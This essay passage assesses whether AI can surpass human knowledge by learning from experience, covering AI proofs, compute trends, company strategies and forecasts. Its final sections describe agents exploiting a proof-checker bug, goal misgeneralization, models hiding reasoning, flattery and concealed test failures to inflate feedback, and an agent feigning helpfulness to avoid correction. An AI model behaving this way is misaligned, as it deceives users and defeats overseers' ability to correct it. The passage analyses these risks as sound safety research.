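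For most of history, people had to understand a hard problem deeply to solve it, so a solution was good evidence of understanding. If an AI system produces a proof that nobody can follow, the solution no longer shows that anyone understands the problem. This has the same structure as reward hacking, because a whole field can solve more problems without gaining the understanding that solutions used to indicate.

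People, too, can check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student verifying every step of a difficult manuscript. When Fortnow's adviser asked for the intuition behind it, Fortnow "had nothing". Fortnow adds that people's first versions of proofs are often hard to read and that clearer ones tend to follow.

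The October and November results illustrate both possibilities. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An even more elementary one, described in Cook's (2026) *An elementary refutation of ETH*, appeared within a month, and by then the blogger Siggy (2026) was outlining the argument in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. People had learned something from the machine's proof, as the grandmasters did from AlphaZero. Learning from the Riemann proof may take far longer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years, according to Torres.

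OpenAI has partly accepted the criticism. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says it has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. This should help, but the medallists' objection also concerns what companies choose to pursue, and experts have limited time to explain results that machines produce by the hundred.

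### Which kind of "beyond" each case meets

Solutions to the open problems are weak evidence that a system outperforms its sources. The definition compares average scores on a chosen set of tasks, and every person scores zero on a list of unsolved problems, so a system that solves even one beats everyone. Including problems that people had already solved would make the comparison much fairer and the result less obvious. AlphaZero's results don't have this problem, because its opponents played the same games under the same rules.

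It is also hard to say whether an open problem counts as unfamiliar, because the training text contains no solution but may contain nearly every idea the solution needs. The table gives the most reasonable verdict for each case. In the first column of verdicts, "on this problem" means that the system succeeded where people had not, which doesn't make it the better mathematician overall.

| Case | Outperformed its sources | Solved an unfamiliar task | Made a discovery | Known origin |
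|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes, without human examples | No, it practised the same games | Yes, new chess ideas | Self-play and search |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not alone | Unclear | Yes | Expert guidance; training undisclosed |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | On this problem | Probably | Yes | Long search; training undisclosed |
| Unique Games Conjecture | On this problem | Probably, given the new construction | Yes | Mostly one-prompt release; training undisclosed |
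| Four-dimensional Poincaré | On this problem | Unclear, since one proof follows a human programme | Yes | Training undisclosed |
| HAWK | Not alone | Unclear | Yes | Work with one researcher; training undisclosed |
| CRISPR-like enzyme | Not shown | Unclear | Disputed | Extent of human guidance disputed |
| GPT-6 proteins | Not shown | Unclear | New proteins of uncertain value | General and specialised models |
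| Remote Labor Index | No | Unclear | No | Training undisclosed |

Discovery is therefore the best-supported of the three meanings, which is surprising because it seemed the most demanding. Discovery is easier to establish in mathematics, because a proof can be checked exactly and, for a famous open problem, there are decades of evidence that nobody had solved it.

The role of experience in these discoveries is much less certain. Only the game-playing programs have a published training history that shows what that role was. A direct test for the language models would compare how often a base model and the version trained by reinforcement learning solve the same problem, given the same proof checker and the same 14 million tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI could run this test, but neither has published one.

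## Why the argument matters for AI progress and oversight

If Silver and Sutton are right, AI developers will depend less and less on what people have written. To improve a model, a company will instead need computing power for millions of attempts, environments to run them in, and checks that separate good attempts from bad ones. It could then keep improving its models after the useful text runs out. But the models would also gain abilities that no person has demonstrated, and people would find those abilities harder to supervise.

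### Text, computing power and environments

Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens has a wide 90 percent interval, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the central figure. The estimate dates from June 2024, and such forecasts have changed before. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out before 2026.

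Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes this and notes that nearly all of today's models learned from the public web. Companies and hospitals hold a great deal of private data that could make models more useful, but using it would only postpone the shortage.

Reinforcement learning has grown from a small part of training to a large one. DeepSeek used about 147,000 chip-hours to turn its base model into R1, roughly 5 percent of the chip-hours used to train the base model. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says that the stages after general pretraining have begun to match or overtake it in computation. Those stages also include training on selected examples, so the comparison doesn't give an exact figure for reinforcement learning, and the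 leading laboratories rarely publish the split.

Reinforcement learning uses so much computation because it gets little information from each attempt. A model training on a 10,000-token text has 10,000 predictions to correct, and the chips can process them all at once. To practise on a problem, the model may have to write 10,000 tokens one after another, and then learns only whether the final answer was right.

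Computing power is growing fast enough to support a lot of this learning. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Multiplied together, these give roughly tenfold annual growth in *effective compute*, which is computation adjusted for how efficiently developers use it. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year.

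How much it helps to make ten times as many attempts depends on the starting model. Suppose a task requires an unbroken series of correct steps, and the model has just enough attempts to succeed once. With ten times as many attempts, a model that guesses among ten options at each step can solve tasks that are one step longer, while a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time can solve tasks about 22 steps longer.

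Adding environments is harder than adding chips, because people have to build them. AppWorld's developers needed five months to produce its data. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that the kind of environment matters as well as the learning algorithm, and favors deterministic ones, where the same action always has the same result. If an unchanged program can pass a test one day and fail it the next, the learner can't easily tell whether its last change helped. But customers, patients and markets are not deterministic, so a developer who followed this advice strictly would give up much of the work people would pay for.

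### The companies

Silver left Google DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to use reinforcement learning to build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round ever in Europe, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In September it added six people with the title of cofounder, including Junhyuk Oh, who worked on AlphaStar and DiscoRL and will run reinforcement learning at the company.

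Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026) describes the company as "anti-LLM", meaning opposed to large language models, and its planned systems as "superlearners". The company will train them on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which it rents from Google. Stanciuc's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026) reports that the company had no product at the time of the deal in June. The valuation therefore reflects investors' confidence in Silver and is weak evidence of whether the approach works.

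Sutton and Javed announced their own company, Oak Lab, in July 2026. Its agents are supposed to learn continually from their own first-person experience, 胡 reported. Sutton and Javed told Sequoia Capital that their target is a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. A single leading AI chip uses dozens of times more. Silver and Sutton made a shared argument in their 2025 essay, but their plans are now quite different. Silver is renting a large amount of computing power, while Sutton wants to need very little.

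The largest laboratories have taken up part of the argument. They pretrain a model on human text, apply reinforcement learning to it, and then release it with fixed weights. The model already learns much from experience in this process, but it still learns from human text first.

### Whether to start from human data

Sutton regards the human starting point as a hindrance, in keeping with *The Bitter Lesson*. In the July speech that 胡 reported, Sutton said an agent should discover even three-dimensional space and the laws of physics for itself, calling them contents of one particular world. In the Sequoia Capital interview, however, Sutton credited language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence.

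Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied to Sutton in an October 2025 essay, *Animals vs Ghosts*. He pointed out that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has already shaped its brain, and it could not learn to run by sending random signals to its muscles. Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give a network a starting point without repeating millions of years of selection.

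The comparison helps the case for pretraining, but it doesn't show that text is the right starting point. Evolution gave the zebra ways to move and perceive, whereas pretraining gives a model people's conclusions. Karpathy partly accepted this, telling Patel the same month that models rely too much on memorised knowledge and that researchers should try to remove much of it while keeping the ability to think. Karpathy also criticised reinforcement learning, because one reward at the end of a long attempt gives so little information about which steps were good.

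Sutskever, who now leads Safe Superintelligence, sees a different problem in how poorly models generalise. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expected the second to have the better career and said that today's models resemble the first. In his view, more practice environments would make models better at what they practise without giving them the second student's ability to generalise. He also suspected that developers choose practice tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on, which would make test scores overstate a model's general ability.

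Sutskever concluded that AI was returning to an age of research, in which new ideas matter more than scale. Lambert wrote in October, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), that Sutskever had in some ways been early. Lambert argued that research has since become much easier because AI agents can do the programming, and that good ideas are becoming more valuable than good execution.

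For open-ended tasks, the evidence so far favours starting from human data. A learner needs some successes to reinforce, and training on human text is the easiest known way to get them in thousands of subjects at once. Nobody has yet built a system as broad as a language model from experience alone. Programs have learned Go without human data, but this is weak evidence about open-ended tasks because even random play in Go produces a winner.

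Sutton could still be right about the long run. Reinforcement learning favours methods that a model already uses with some success, so a model trained on human text may rarely try a better method that people never use. AlphaGo, for example, probably would not have found its 37th move by imitation alone. The best test would be to train two systems on the same open-ended tasks with the same total computation, one starting from text and the other from scratch. Ineffable Intelligence has enough money to try this on a moderate scale.

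### Forecasts that depend on experience

The DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays from Google DeepMind, released *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) on 19 November 2026. The essay sets out four routes from *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI at about human level, to superintelligence. In the longer report by Genewein and colleagues, AI counts as superintelligent only if it is more capable than large organisations of people. The last column of the table below is an assessment based on their descriptions.

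| Route | How it would work | Reliance on learning from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers train larger models on more data | High once useful text runs short |
| New paradigms | Researchers replace or greatly change current methods | Depends on the method; one candidate is reinforcement learning from the start |
| Agent coordination | Huge numbers of human-level agents work together | Low, since the gain can come from numbers and specialisation |
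| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems help to build better AI systems | High for models that train on their predecessors' results, lower for better code and chips |

The routes can run in parallel. The coordination route matters most if Silver and Sutton are wrong, because a million agents that each think no better than a person might still outperform any human organisation. Genewein and colleagues leave open how well nearly identical agents would work together. Copies of one model tend to share its mistakes, so they may lack the advantage a human team gets from members who know different things.

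Some supporters of these routes think AGI could arrive within a few years. Demis Hassabis said in May 2026 that it could arrive in four years or sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). By October his estimate was two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI", his term for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, before 2028 at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

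Human-level AI doesn't have to surpass people, so in principle it could learn mostly from human examples. But Legg co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, which reports a fairly broad consensus that current methods are not enough to reach even human level. The missing ingredients it lists include continual learning and practice at making decisions in interactive environments, so Legg's forecast probably depends partly on AI learning from experience. Hassabis's standard is higher, as the proposed test with general relativity suggests, but that test requires a discovery without specifying how the system should learn to make it.

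In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) relies more directly on checkable rewards, extrapolating from AI's recent progress in subjects with checkable answers to AI research. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

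Lambert expects models to become superhuman at engineering large computer systems within a few years, which will make experiments much easier to run. But Lambert doesn't think this will make the models "dramatically different in nature".

The first half of Patel's forecast is plausible because much of AI research can be checked by training a model and measuring its score. The second half requires skills learned from checkable work to carry over to fields such as law, management and teaching, where results often can't be checked quickly. In the experiments on bouncing balls and data structures, gains shrank as the tasks became less like the ones the models had practised. Those models were small, and automated researchers might find methods that generalise better, but this transfer is the step for which Patel has the least evidence.

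### The limit set by slow experiments

Faster thinking can shorten a project only by the time people would have spent thinking. If thinking takes up a share f of a project and AI makes it s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, four for planning and analysis and six for laboratory work and trials. If AI makes the planning and analysis 1,000 times faster (f = 0.4, s = 1,000), those four years shrink to about a day and a half. The laboratory work and trials still take six years, so the whole project is 1.67 times faster. Making the AI another thousand times faster would save only about another day and a half.

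Running more experiments at once helps, but an agent that learns from results has to wait for one round to finish before it can design the next. OpenAI's protein project needed six rounds. Six rounds would take less than a week if each took a day, but thirty years if each were a five-year trial of a heart drug, however many patients took part. A better learner might need two rounds instead of six, which would save more time in the drug trials than any increase in thinking speed.

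A simulator can replace some experiments if people already understand the system well enough to simulate it. Genewein and colleagues note that nobody can simulate new organisms or the weather precisely over long periods. An agent could propose a new biological mechanism in seconds and still need months of laboratory work to find out whether it exists.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss a more fundamental limit, which one of the team, Alexander Lerchner, calls the *abstraction barrier*. Lerchner hypothesizes that a system trained mainly on human writing inherits people's concepts and can't form basic new ones from raw observations. To illustrate this, the team imagines a modern model trained on an equally large amount of text that contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could arrive at general relativity without the concepts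 of calculus or electromagnetism.

That seems right for general relativity, but people needed more than two centuries and many new observations to get there from Newton. A more useful question is whether the model could take the next step. AlphaZero formed chess concepts that grandmasters didn't know, although it learned them in an exactly simulated game. The barrier is still a hypothesis for physical concepts. If it is real, an AI has to learn from the physical world to form new ones, and it can learn only as fast as physical events happen.

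Silver and Sutton suggest that the time needed for physical experiments may have the benefit of naturally slowing AI's self-improvement. This effect would be strongest for drugs, materials and chip factories, and much weaker for AI software, where an experiment usually means training another model. Such experiments can still be slow and expensive, which is why Lin and colleagues replaced most of them with predictions.

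Research also tends to become harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the historical rate of chip progress takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. This would more than make up for the extra thinking required, but each of those researchers would still have to wait for experiments. The growing difficulty of research is therefore least reliable as a brake on progress in AI research, where sudden acceleration would matter most for safety.

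### Understanding and judging what agents learn

According to Import AI's (2025) summary, Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan already assumed that AI's abilities are not capped at the human level, so people will have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. Learning from experience makes supervision harder because a new solution may resemble nothing the supervisor has seen, whereas an imitated one can be compared with the human work it came from.

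How hard it is to oversee such agents probably depends on the subject. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, observes that superhuman chess still follows the rules of chess, so people can follow AlphaZero's games even when its style seems alien. The grandmasters who studied its ideas improved. In a field without fixed rules, such as company strategy, an expert might not recognise what kind of plan an agent was following, let alone judge whether it was good.

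Current models reason in words, which gives developers some help with oversight. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that people can monitor this reasoning for scheming and deception, and that developers should work to keep it readable. Silver and Sutton expect agents to find more efficient ways of thinking, perhaps with symbols or continuous numbers that people can't read. They acknowledge that moving away from human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that newer models already show less of their reasoning.

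A laboratory could refuse to train models whose reasoning people can't read, but if those models were more capable or cheaper to run, its competitors would have a strong reason to use them. Rewarding only correct answers also does nothing to keep a model's reasoning readable. R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning.

Developers also need to measure abilities beyond their own, a challenge Genewein and colleagues call the *evaluation problem*. Their paper describes a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents then warned their peers, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

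Paglieri and colleagues think the cheating could have been contained if these agents had been able to penalise cheats or call in the experimenters. This is encouraging because agents can check far more work than people can. But agents built from the same model may overlook the same faults or persuade one another to ignore them, so people would still need some way to check the agents' monitoring.

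### Whether feedback can correct unwanted aims

A model that imitates people picks up some of their aims along with their abilities. Reinforcement learning instead strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, and this can go wrong even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The agent had learned to play competently but with the wrong aim, and its behavior during training could not have revealed this.

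Silver and Sutton reply that people can correct rewards as they go, by reporting how satisfied they are with the results. They discuss a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth. With their design, signs of human concern would change the reward long before that happened.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that this leaves the central problem unsolved. Byrnes's essay *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* starts from the fact that an agent can influence the signal meant to correct it. Suppose honest coaching would raise a user's reported satisfaction from 6 to 7 out of 10, while flattery and hiding bad test results would raise it to 9. The feedback then rewards deceit, and because the user seems pleased, no correction follows.

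Byrnes also notes that engineers already fix agents by watching for bad behaviour and changing the reward. This works while an agent is too weak to interfere. A more capable agent, such as the paperclip maker, might foresee that people would change its reward if its behaviour worried them, and so appear helpful until they could no longer stop it.

ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 partly supports both sides. Users' ratings probably encouraged it, as Byrnes would predict, but OpenAI soon corrected it, as Silver and Sutton would hope. The correction worked because the flattery was obvious and the model did nothing to prevent its own withdrawal, so the case doesn't test the situation that worries Byrnes most.

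The best answer to Byrnes is that developers don't have to rely on feedback alone. A model pretrained on human text has already learned much of what people mean by honesty, consent and getting fit, so developers don't have to convey all of this through a single number. They can train the model on those concepts before it becomes very capable, read its reasoning while it is still readable, and limit what it can do without permission. Correction then only has to keep a fairly well-behaved agent behaving well, and developers can practise it on weak agents whose mistakes do little damage.

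This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because a model can understand honesty without being honest, and heavy training on a flawed reward may weaken whatever good behaviour it started with. The answer also depends on the human data that Sutton wants to do without. An agent that learned everything from its own experience would not start with human concepts of right and wrong, and its developers would have to teach these through rewards, which is where Byrnes's objection is strongest.
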